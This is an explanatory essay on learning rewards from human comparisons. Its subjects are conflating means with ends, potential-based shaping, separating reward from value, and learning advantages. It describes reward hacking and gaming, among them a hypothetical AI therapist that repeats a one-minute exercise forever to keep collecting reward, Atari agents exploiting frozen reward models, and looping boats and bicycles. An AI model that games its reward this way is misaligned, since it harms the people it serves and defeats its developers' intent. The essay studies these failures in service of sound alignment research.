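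Their main practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists often use exposure therapy, in which the patient encounters something that triggers the compulsion and tries to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose developers train a reward model on choices between transcripts of professional therapy. The model will probably assign reward for getting a patient to hold out for a minute, because this is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the reward stops too. The AI therapist might then get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

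A company that noticed this would fix it, but Marklund and colleagues reply that the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat, which would need its own fix. I think this is right, but the example assumes that training optimises the therapist's behaviour over many sessions with the same patient. In the usual chatbot training, each reply is a whole episode, so there is no later step at which to collect the same reward again and the loop can't arise within the training problem. Conflating means with ends can still do harm there, as when a rater prefers code that only looks reliable. Looping is more of a concern for agents trained on long tasks with a fitted reward at every step, like the system in the earlier example that keeps collecting credit for steps towards its own shutdown.

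### Boats and bicycles

Researchers knew that rewarding means could backfire long before anyone fitted reward models to human comparisons. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case involving an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The developers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent earned its reward by hitting targets along the course. According to the Manhattan Institute, the boat found a lagoon with three targets and circled it endlessly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored more points this way than it could have by completing the course normally.

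The agent had therefore learned its task well. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that developers add to make a task easier to learn, and explains that this one changed which policy was best. Rewarding something other than the terminal goal isn't always a mistake, because some shaping rewards provably leave the best policies unchanged, as does a reward made of exact advantages.

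In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal and learned to circle it at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. An agent can gain reward this way whenever the reward for approaching is larger than the penalty for moving away.

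People wrote the reward by hand in both cases, so these cases show how agents respond when means earn reward, but not that fitting a reward to people's choices will produce one that rewards means. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues comes closer to showing this. It found that people who hand out rewards and punishments often grade how good an action is, and that an agent that treats these grades as immediate reward can end up staying in states with no real reward.

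Developers still reward means because doing so often works. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach it, while rewards along the way give the agent something to learn from. Some researchers explain human desires similarly. In their account, evolution seems to have made us want food and play for their own sake, although both contribute to genetic fitness only indirectly.

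### What happened in the Atari experiments

The closest thing to a real case with a learned reward is an experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). The experimenters took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept updating, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. The new agents' reward from the frozen models rose while their game scores fell sharply.

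Videos published with the experiments show what went wrong in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the fitted reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent stays at the top rung indefinitely. This looks very much like the three-state example. The agent can finish the level only once, but it can stay at the top of the ladder for any length of time.

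In his 2025 lecture notes, Van Roy attributes the ladder case to the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues and describes it as the result of fitting a reward to human comparisons. But Montezuma's Revenge wasn't one of the seven games they tested.

The labels in the 2018 experiments were probably not human either. Most of the runs used a program that compared clips by the points scored in them. The experimenters took each frozen reward model from the best of several runs, but they had only one run per game with human labels when they examined the fitted rewards, so the frozen models were almost certainly trained on the program's labels. If so, human foresight can't explain the ladder's reward, because the program only counted points.

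The ladder could also have earned a reward through imprecise timing, which is the 2018 paper's explanation. Each clip lasted 25 steps and received a single label. If the agent scores near the end of a clip, the label shows only that the clip as a whole was better, and the reward model can spread the credit over the steps that led up to the score. In some runs, the program also automatically labelled clips of an expert's play as better than the agent's first clips, which were recorded after the agent had practised imitating the expert. These labels could lead the reward model to credit whatever the expert did more often than the agent on the way to scoring, possibly including climbing ladders.

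So the ladder shows an agent treating a means as an end, but it is a poor example of the mechanism in the second theorem. The same caution applies to a 2017 observation that Marklund and colleagues cite. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their fitted reward sometimes worked better than the true one because it credited behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. This observation concerned robot tasks with 1,400 labels, which came from a program rather than from people.

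The runs with human labels are better evidence. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, and the agents sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Hitting the ball is useful almost entirely because of what follows. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. People also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The experimenters hoped this would encourage exploration, but it produced what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

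The contractors did this even though they were instructed to judge only what they could see in the clip. But the instructions may also have contributed, because the 2017 guide for Breakout, which the 2018 experimenters seem to have followed, listed hitting the ball as good play alongside breaking blocks. People also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

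In other tasks, rewarding the means to a goal helped. Passing cars in the driving game Enduro is hard to learn through random exploration, and Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards it. Their agent outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. A simulated four-legged robot also learned better from people's labels than from a program's labels, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The two properties that Marklund and colleagues identified may explain the Enduro result, since a driver can pass one car after another and the true reward is therefore never far away.

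In the 2018 experiments, agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When people or the program kept labelling new clips, they could mark down an exploit once it became common. It isn't obvious that continued labelling would also work against conflation, because the second theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons covering every state. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of the value more accurate.

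It might help if people changed how they value the means. The third theorem assumes that they value each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. But someone who has watched an agent sit on a ladder for ten minutes may stop expecting it to fetch the key, and so stop giving it credit for being there. Neither the theorems nor the Atari experiments address whether raters revise their expectations this way, or whether they do so quickly enough to matter.

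### Means and lookalikes

A reward model can also credit something that is neither an end nor a means. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping towards the window and missing, and collected fitted reward without making an arrest. Marklund and colleagues infer that the reward model was crediting near misses, and they treat this as a separate problem from conflation. A near miss resembles a catch on the screen, but a person who understood the game would have no particular reason to value it.

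The two errors call for different remedies. If a reward model scores a near miss as if it were a catch, comparisons between the two should correct it, because people will consistently prefer the catch and give the near miss no special credit. If it assigns reward to a valuable position for its own sake, people's answers will keep supporting the error, because people do prefer the agent to be at the top of the ladder rather than the bottom. Correcting that error requires a different choice model or a different question.

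The same distinction applies to language models, where it is harder to notice that a means has been learned as an end. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer replies. Raters might prefer them because they expect the extra detail to be useful later, in which case the score for length includes that expected benefit. They might simply enjoy reading long replies, which would be a terminal preference. Or they might be indifferent to length, but the long replies in the dataset happened to be more accurate, so the reward model learned to use length as a proxy for accuracy.

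A high score for length is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the reward model has confused a means with an end. One could first show raters pairs of replies that differ only in length. If the raters have no preference but the reward model does, the model has learned a feature that only correlates with what they want. If they prefer the longer reply, one could then test whether they still do when they know the extra detail won't help them. Marklund and colleagues ran neither this test nor any other experiment with a language model, and they list measuring the problem in real environments as future work.

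## Fitting immediate reward and expected future value separately

If people judge a clip partly by where it ends, a reward model with a single output must combine what they saw and what they expect into one number. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions instead, a reward function for what happens in the clip and a value function for the state it ends in. They want only the reward function, and they fit the value function to capture whatever would otherwise distort it. Someone who deliberately wants to learn instrumental preferences would keep both, but the method's guarantees are weaker for that use.

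### Two functions and one loss

The data are the same as in the standard method, and the clips in a pair can have different lengths, starting states and final states. A program fits a reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ and a value $V_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers, by giving each clip its bootstrapped return as a score and minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(h,h')\in D} \log \sigma\left(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + V_\theta(s_T) - \sum_t r_\theta(s'_t,a'_t) - V_\theta(s'_{T'})\right)$$

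where $h$ is the chosen clip. Setting $V_\theta$ to zero everywhere gives back the standard method.

This loss doesn't force $V_\theta$ to be the value that would actually follow from $r_\theta$. The program doesn't need a model of how the environment works, and it doesn't assume that the person has an accurate one. $V_\theta$ is whatever set of numbers best explains which endings people like, including endings they like by mistake.

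When Alice eats vegetables for her health, the standard method attributes their whole 2.4 lead over ice cream to reward. The correct split is −3 from reward, because she prefers the taste of ice cream, and +5.4 from the expected future value of her state after the evening.

Without the second function, the fitted reward also depends on which endings people happen to see. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions from the same state, worth 0 and 0.5. Suppose the worse action's clip ends in a state worth 1, and the better action's clip ends in a state worth −1. The worse action's clip is then worth 1.5 more in total, so people choose it about 82% of the time. If this pair is common enough in the dataset, the standard method gives the worse action the higher reward. The selection of clips could make the fitted reward rank the actions in any order if the endings differ enough in value.

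### What the value function records

$V$ is a record of how much people want each state, for any reason. To find the instrumental part, we have to subtract what the state is worth in itself, which is why $r$ matters even to someone who is mainly interested in $V$. In the three-state example from the previous section, with a prize of 20 and an average reward of 1.1 per step, the subtraction gives:

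| State | Reward | Value | Part of the value that comes from later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 0 |

Values here count each reward minus the average, so the last column is the value minus the reward, plus 1.1. The instrumental and terminal goals have similar values, but the instrumental goal is valuable entirely because of what follows it, while the terminal goal is valuable entirely in itself. A reward model that had learned only the values in the middle column couldn't tell them apart.

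The last column gives the strength of an instrumental preference, but not what the state is a means to. Alice's preference for a vegetable dinner gets the same number whether she expects the dinner to keep her healthy or to impress her doctor. Recovering the reason would require a model of what she thinks leads to what, which this method deliberately avoids fitting.

### How the reward can survive false beliefs

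Marklund and Van Roy's main theorem assumes two axioms. The first is that some reward function, summed over time, reproduces the person's preferences between endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it. The imagined future can be wrong, since the axiom requires only that the person imagine the same policy and transition probabilities for every choice.

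These axioms imply that some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, $r$ also reproduces their preferences between futures. A program that fits the choices perfectly has therefore found a usable reward function, even if the person is badly wrong about the world.

The proof relies on clips that end in the same state. The person's forecast adds the same amount to all of them, so their ranking depends only on $r$. Enough comparisons between long clips of this kind determine every reward up to a change of scale and zero point. Suppose the best state-action pair is worth 1, the worst 0, and some other pair 0.6. A hundred steps of the 0.6 pair beat a clip with 50 of the best and 50 of the worst, but lose to a clip with 70 of the best and 30 of the worst, which places the pair's reward between 0.5 and 0.7.

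This reasoning doesn't carry over to $V$. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers, and there are two possible final states, one worth 0 and the other worth 0.3. If the second were worth 0.6 instead, the person would still rank every pair of clips in the same order. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the immediate reward, which is the part Marklund and Van Roy want, but not of $V$. Recovering $V$ as well requires assuming logistic noise, under which how often the person chooses one clip over another shows how much higher it scores.

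The second axiom requires the person to believe that a clip has only a temporary effect on the future, so that the long-run frequency of each state is the same wherever the agent starts. This condition fails in applications with irreversible events. If one clip ends with the agent permanently disabled and another doesn't, the two imagined futures can differ by a fixed amount per step for ever, and no finite value for the final state can express that.

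The person's beliefs also affect the reward in one way. The pair the proof constructs uses reward minus the average reward the person expects, so higher expectations produce a lower reward at every step. This doesn't matter in a task that never ends, because the shift is the same for all policies. But when a task's length depends on the agent, shifting the reward can make the agent hurry or dawdle, as the delivery van experiments showed.

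### A test with two simulated people

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One knows that the robot can't pass through walls, while the other believes that it can leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and so places a high value on the other corners. Each compares random walks of length 3, and the program learns only from their choices.

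The method recovered nearly the same reward function from both. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was about 0.1 on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Marklund and Van Roy had made the problem harder by removing clips that ended in the same state, but this is still a lot of data for 25 rewards and 25 values, about eight times the number of answers that Knox and colleagues analysed in their first van experiment. An error of 0.1 may still be too large, because in the three-state example an error of less than 0.05 by the same measure can make the agent stop halfway.

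Multiplying the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower. The logistic curve explains why. When two clips have equally good endings, an extra point of reward raises the chance of choosing a clip from 50% to 73%. When the clip's ending already puts it 8 points ahead, the same extra point raises that chance by only 0.02 percentage points, too small a change to detect with any realistic dataset. So the reward is hardest to measure when instrumental preferences are strongest, which is also when a little conflation does the most harm.

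Comparing clips with the same final state speeds up learning, and the gain was largest when values were large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly simulates preferences between full trajectories that begin and end in the same state. The paper's justification is that this avoids relying on a wrong model of human preferences, although it makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. These pairs also can't be used to learn instrumental preferences, because the value of the shared final state cancels and the answers contain no information about $V$. A dataset for learning both the reward and $V$ therefore also needs pairs with different final states.

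The simulated people chose according to the formula that the program was fitting. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works when the choice model is right, even when the person is mistaken about walls. The reported error covers only the reward, so we don't know how accurately the program recovered the two sets of values.

### Potential-based shaping

Whether $r$ and $V$ can be separated in practice depends on an older result about rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999 as a safe way to give an agent extra rewards. A designer assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. The designer then adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

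$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this holds in all environments, because the cancellation doesn't depend on transition probabilities.

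The simulated bicycle that circled its goal had a shaping reward without this property. The agent earned reward for approaching the goal and lost nothing for moving away. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward for approaching, so a full circle would have earned nothing extra.

This also shows the danger of using the value of a state as the reward for being in it. In the three-state example, an agent rewarded this way stays at the instrumental goal and collects 16.8 per step. Suppose we instead use the value function as the potential and add the change in value to the true reward. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns −1, because the value doesn't change, while moving on to the terminal goal earns −1 + 2.1 = 1.1. A full lap still earns 19 points in total, and the agent keeps going. The agent gets an extra 16.8 for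 reaching the instrumental goal, but it has to lose that amount before it can earn it again.

### Two explanations of the same choices

The same cancellation limits what a program can learn from comparisons. Suppose that $(r,V)$ explains a person's choices, and consider an alternative explanation in which some potential has moved from the value function into the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

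With discounting, the bootstrapped return of a clip with $T$ steps is $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r + \gamma^T V(s_T)$. Under the alternative, the reward terms contribute an extra $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the value term contributes an extra $-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. The final state's potential cancels, which leaves

$$B'(h) = B(h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $B$ is the bootstrapped return. (Marklund and Van Roy don't discount within a clip, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.) If both clips in a pair start in the same state, both lose the same amount. The two explanations then predict the same choices at the same frequencies, however many such pairs people compare.

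On the grid where each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches its goal, we can use minus the distance to the goal as both the value and the potential. In the first explanation, the person dislikes all steps equally and wants the agent to be close to the goal as a means of finishing sooner. In the second, the person doesn't care where the agent ends up but has a terminal dislike of steps in the wrong direction. Each of those steps costs 2 points, while steps towards the goal cost nothing.

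| Clip | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, starting 5 away | −2 − 3 = −5 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it, starting 5 away | −2 − 7 = −9 | −4 |
| One step away from it, starting 2 away | −1 − 3 = −4 | −2 |
| One step towards it, starting 8 away | −1 − 7 = −8 | 0 |

The first clip scores 4 higher than the second under both explanations, so we can't tell from this pair whether people value closeness as a means or dislike backtracking in itself. We can tell from the last two clips, which start in different places. If people value closeness as a means, they choose the step away from the goal about 98% of the time, because it ends closer, compared with about 12% if they dislike backtracking in itself.

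The two explanations are hard to tell apart for the same reason that shaping is safe. An agent trained on either reward would take the shortest route, so the ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants to train a good policy in this environment. But it determines whether the person's wish for closeness appears in $V$, where we would look for instrumental preferences, or in $r$, where it looks like a terminal one.

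### Which comparisons and assumptions help

Varied starting states help because $-\Phi(s_0)$ no longer cancels. In the simplest design, people also compare still frames, which are clips with no steps and a score of $V(s)$. Under logistic noise, asking which of two states they would rather have the agent in gives the difference in value between them. Comparing a one-step clip with a still frame of its final state gives the reward for that step, since both end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy's definition allows clips of zero length, but it isn't clear how a real rater would interpret a comparison between a clip and its own final frame.

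The clips also need to vary in length, or at least last more than one step. If every clip lasts one step, we can add any function $g(s')$ to the reward for arriving in state $s'$ and subtract it from that state's value without changing any clip's score, wherever the clips start.

Another option is to let the reward depend only on the current state. The shaping term also depends on the next state, so such a reward can't contain it, except for a few special potentials. Some comparisons still carry no information about $r$. Marklund and colleagues found that when two single steps start from the same state, that state's reward cancels and only the values of the two end states remain. To learn about $r$ from a shared start, people need to compare longer clips, ideally two different routes to the same place.

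Marklund and Van Roy let the reward depend only on the state and action, which is a much weaker restriction than it appears. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward of this kind can express every potential-based shaping. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem still holds in that case because it assumes preferences over all clips, including clips with different starts. Its proof compares every state-action pair followed by one common final state. In a deterministic environment, most of those clips are impossible, such as one in which a robot steps left and arrives on the far side of the room. Their experiment used only possible moves, but it had varied starts and a reward that depended only on the state.

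Chatbots are a particularly bad case if the state is the entire conversation so far, because two different conversations that begin with the same prompt never end in the same state. Suppose we add any change $g$ to the rewards of individual messages, and subtract the sum of $g$ over the messages so far from the value of each state. Every conversation that begins with that prompt keeps its score, so we can't use comparisons from a single prompt to determine how to divide a score between reward and value.

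The ambiguity matters here because the alternative reward could be zero for every message. We could rule that out by fixing the value at zero when the conversation ends, but this assumes that the person expects nothing to come of it afterwards. More promising remedies are to compare stretches from different conversations, or to describe states more coarsely, for example as "the student now understands fractions", so that different conversations can lead to the same state.

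### If people grade decisions instead

All of this assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return. If they judge by summed advantage instead, the fitted $V$ may contain no information about future value. In a deterministic environment, a clip's summed advantage is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. The program can reproduce the summed advantage exactly by treating advantages as rewards and setting $V$ to zero, which is the second explanation in the grid example. Marklund and Van Roy show that if the person understands the environment, the resulting reward still ranks policies correctly there. If the person has false beliefs, the reward can fail to do so, and the joint method then does no better than the others.

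The van experiments suggest that real people might fall between the two. The flexible model that Knox and colleagues fitted gave the final state a weight of 0.94 and the starting state a weight of −0.53. Suppose that a person judged exactly this way, with correct values. Because the van's moves leave nothing to chance, the joint method could match all their choices with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + 0.53\,\big[V(s') - V(s)\big], \qquad V'(s) = 0.41\,V(s)$$

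The value function would then contain only about two-fifths of each real value, and the rest would be in the reward as potential-based shaping. A van trained on this reward would still drive well, but anyone who read $V'$ as the instrumental preferences would underestimate all of them by more than half. This calculation treats averages over 50 people as if they described one person, so it only illustrates the size of the problem.

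Marklund and Van Roy mention an easy extension that would cover such people, which is to add a third fitted function $U(s_0)$ for the starting state. It makes the choice model more general, but it also cancels the benefit of varied starts. If we move a potential from $V$ into the reward and add the same potential to $U$, the $-\Phi(s_0)$ that used to give the alternative away disappears:

$$\sum_t r' + V'(s_T) + \big[U(s_0) + \Phi(s_0)\big] = \sum_t r + V(s_T) + U(s_0)$$

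With three free functions, separating means from ends requires either a restriction on the reward or outside knowledge of how much people correct for the starting position. It would be safer to find out how people judge before fitting a model this flexible.

### Other limits on what choices reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of the reward several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. They assume that the environment is known and that the comparisons depend only on return, so their choice model does not include value.

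| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips with any start and length | Nothing, apart from transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the usual starting states | Shaping whose potential is the same in all those starting states |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the reward, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero |
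| Choices of actions by an imperfect expert | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |

The second row agrees with the derivation above, since a potential that is equal at every start subtracts the same amount from every score. In the third row, noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes shows how close two clips are, but this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

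The last row matters when the reward is later used somewhere else. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, a win is worth 11, a loss is worth −10, and the two are equally likely. An expert's choices reveal only the average of 0.5, which would be the same if a win were worth −10 and a loss 11. If the chance of winning later rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 8.9 under the first reward and −7.9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose outcome probabilities change, the reward learned from such data could imply any expected reward. This ambiguity also arises when people grade decisions, but not when they compare clips and judge what happened in them, because they then see whether the gamble was won.

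Data from a second environment with different odds would resolve the ambiguity in the gamble. According to Skalse and colleagues, Cao and colleagues observed in 2021 that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity. But new environments alone can't reveal shaping that is written in terms of the next state, because such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in all of them. Changing how much people care about the future could in principle reveal it. A potential that cancels with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't cancel with 0.5, so if the same reward function has to explain choices made under both, and the states are well connected, the potential must be constant. Developers can't set a rater's discount factor, but they could ask raters to consider only the next hour or the whole year.

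These results also assume that we know how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied the problem of inferring preferences and irrationality together. Under the logistic formula, someone who usually picks the clip they prefer makes the same choices as someone with exactly opposite preferences who usually picks the clip they like less. No amount of choice data can distinguish them, so we have to assume some competence. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people choose the clip they prefer more than half the time.

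Fitting immediate reward and expected future value separately protects the learned reward from only one kind of error. If people forecast badly, the mistake goes into $V$. If they misjudge the clip itself, for instance by paying more attention to the last second than to the first, the model has no separate term for that mistake, so it can distort the reward.

False beliefs can also mislead reward learning when people rate single trajectories instead of comparing two. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Gong and Zhang (2020) show that an agent may infer the wrong reward from such ratings unless it allows for the person's mistaken beliefs about the environment. In Gong and Zhang's model, raters judge how far a trajectory departs from what they *think* is optimal, which is closer to regret than to bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that ratings could also be modelled with bootstrapped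 return, but they haven't compared the two approaches.

### Extensions since 2024

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents the training algorithm most similar to the joint method. It also assumes that people add a forecast to the rewards in a clip, but the forecast is about the policy that produced the clip rather than the best possible policy. This seems more realistic for a rater who has watched an agent fail many times. However, the forecast then changes during training, so a single value function fitted to old and new answers together might not describe either set.

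Assmus and colleagues leave reward and value combined. Their algorithm estimates the total difference between two clips from how often people prefer one, then uses it to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. They prove that, if the forecasts are accurate, the direction of improvement calculated from short clips is the same as the one for the whole task, apart from its scale. People's combined judgements of means and ends are therefore enough to improve a policy, as long as people keep supplying new judgements about the current policy. A developer needs to separate the two when the reward function must remain usable after people stop supplying judgements.

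Their analysis also describes a trade-off in clip length. Short clips depend heavily on the forecast, which may be wrong by up to $\nu$. In a clip of $L$ steps, discounting shrinks this error to $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$. But longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, which increases chance variation. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the available viewing time, as the analysis predicts.

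The experiments used automated labels, so they don't test human forecasts. In three simulated robot tasks, a program labelled the clips using the true rewards, and in place of a forecast it used the reward the robot went on to collect. At the longest time horizon, the algorithm beat three others in each of these tasks for at least one of the clip lengths tried. In a language task, a toxicity classifier compared individual sentences written by GPT-J, a model from 2021, without a forecast.

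Two other papers consider different sources of error in beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines labellers' beliefs about the agent's abilities, which would affect the value they give to an unfinished attempt. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds how much errors in the learning program's own model of the environment disturb the fitted reward. The joint method avoids this second problem when the program can observe the state, because it fits both functions without such a model.

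None of these papers fits $r$ and $V$ separately to answers from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the participants and tasks to try bootstrapped return, but left it to future work. Van Roy's December 2025 lecture notes restate the method's formula but report no new experiments. Marklund and colleagues, two of whom invented the method, caution that perfect separation "may be too difficult". An experiment with the delivery van could test fairly cheaply whether the two can be separated, since the experimenters know the true rewards and could check both fitted functions against them.

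## Learning which actions help, without learning the final goal

Separating reward from value requires varied comparisons and strong assumptions about how people judge. A developer who only wants a system to act well can skip this step and learn each action's advantage, which measures how much worse it is than the best available action. In long tasks such as chess, where hardly any move has a reward of its own, the advantage mostly reflects instrumental preferences.

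Researchers developed these methods to get good behaviour with less data or computation, not to remove instrumental preferences or keep them labelled as instrumental. An advantage also doesn't show how much of a preference is instrumental. For Alice's dinners, the system learns only the total difference of 2.4, not how much of it comes from taste and how much from health.

### Why choices determine advantages better than rewards

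Potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged, as well as the best policies. It changes the return from a state $s$ by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, so the change cancels when we compare actions in that state:

$$Q'_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'_*(s) = V_*(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'_*(s,a) = A_*(s,a)$$

On the grid where each step loses 1 point, comparisons with a shared start couldn't show whether a person values closeness to the goal as a means or dislikes backtracking in itself. Under either explanation, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2. If the person values closeness, the step loses 1 point and being farther from the goal loses another point of value. If they dislike backtracking, the step itself loses 2 points. Someone who only wants the advantages therefore doesn't have to choose between the explanations.

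How people judge clips also matters less when the clips share a start. In a task without luck, raters with correct value estimates prefer the same clip whether they grade positions or decisions, so a developer can learn advantages from these pairs without knowing which of the two the raters grade.

Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons identify the reward when they are based on regret, but not when they are based on partial return. However, regret depends on the reward only through the advantages, so regret-based comparisons can only narrow the reward down to a family of functions with the same advantages.

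In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, advantages remove the incentive to stop halfway. The table uses the same numbers as before.

| State and action | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Instrumental goal, move | −1 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal, stay | −1 | 16.8 | −2.1 |
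| Terminal goal, either action | 20 | 18.9 | 0 |

Staying at the instrumental goal loses the agent 1 point plus the average reward of 1.1 it could have earned, so the advantage of staying is −2.1. An agent trained on advantages loses this amount for every step it stays, so it does best by moving on. An agent trained on values is rewarded for its position, even when it makes no progress.

Advantages also leave more room for error than rewards in this example. Raising the reward of the instrumental goal by about 2.3 points, roughly a tenth of the range from −1 to 20, is enough to make the agent stop there. An error in the advantage of staying would have to exceed 2.1, the entire range of the advantages, to have the same effect.

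### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge clips by regret, the standard fitting method already learns advantages. Its loss scores each clip by summing a fitted function over the steps, and the calculation is the same whether the function is called a reward or an advantage. A developer who then runs reinforcement learning on that function is using an advantage as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up by Knox and colleagues, works out the consequences.

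Using exact advantages as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. No action has a positive advantage, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total. Every state has an action with an advantage of 0, so a policy that always picks such an action earns exactly 0. This amounts to potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, and the agent can tell the best action from the immediate reward alone.

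Fitted advantages contain errors, and the most troublesome is a constant added to all of them, which is also the error that could keep the delivery van driving around forever. If every advantage on the grid is 1.5 too high, an agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still reaches the goal, but an agent that maximises its total score keeps wandering to collect points and never gets there.

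An agent that uses fitted advantages as rewards will avoid finishing if it can find a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, and will seek to finish if every loop adds up to less than zero. The researchers tested this rule in 1,080 runs on 90 grids of at most five cells by two, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons from a simulated rater who judged by regret. In each run, they compared an agent that took the action with the highest fitted advantage to one that used the advantages as rewards. The two agents' performance differed in only 75 runs. The rule correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of these, and both agents were close to optimal in the other two.

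A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task, with every step after the end worth 0. In a test on 30 larger grids with three-step clips, agents that treated advantages as rewards did poorly without the extra steps. With the extra steps, they did about as well as agents that acted on the advantages directly. The highest advantage in each state also moved closer to 0 but did not quite reach it.

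Using advantages as rewards can even speed up learning. Across 100 grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on advantages fitted to 100,000 error-free comparisons than when trained on the true reward. This may explain why a method based on a poor model of human choice has worked so well. However, according to the paper, mistaking advantages for rewards often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. All of the paper's comparisons came from simulated raters who judged by regret, so these results don't show whether people judge this way.

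The paper also reinterprets chatbot training, which usually treats each reply as a whole episode. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the reward model's score is a reward, but if the score is an advantage, picking the highest-scoring reply is correct because the rater has already taken later turns into account. The code is the same either way. On this interpretation, chatbot reward models have been learning instrumental preferences, but they are only as good as the raters' expectations about how conversations will go.

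### Contrastive Preference Learning

Fitting advantages and then choosing the best action is still awkward for a robot, whose possible movements form a continuous range. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by fitting the policy itself. Their method (CPL) begins with the regret choice model, in which the probability of preferring clip $h$ to clip $h'$ is

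$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\left(\sum_t \gamma^t A_*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t A_*(s'_t,a'_t)\right)$$

They then borrow a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in this setting takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, and its probabilities reveal the advantages:

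$$\pi_*(a \mid s) = e^{A_*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_*(a \mid s)$$

(The value of a state now includes the bonus, so even the best action usually has a slightly negative advantage.) Substituting this into the choice model removes the advantage, and what remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

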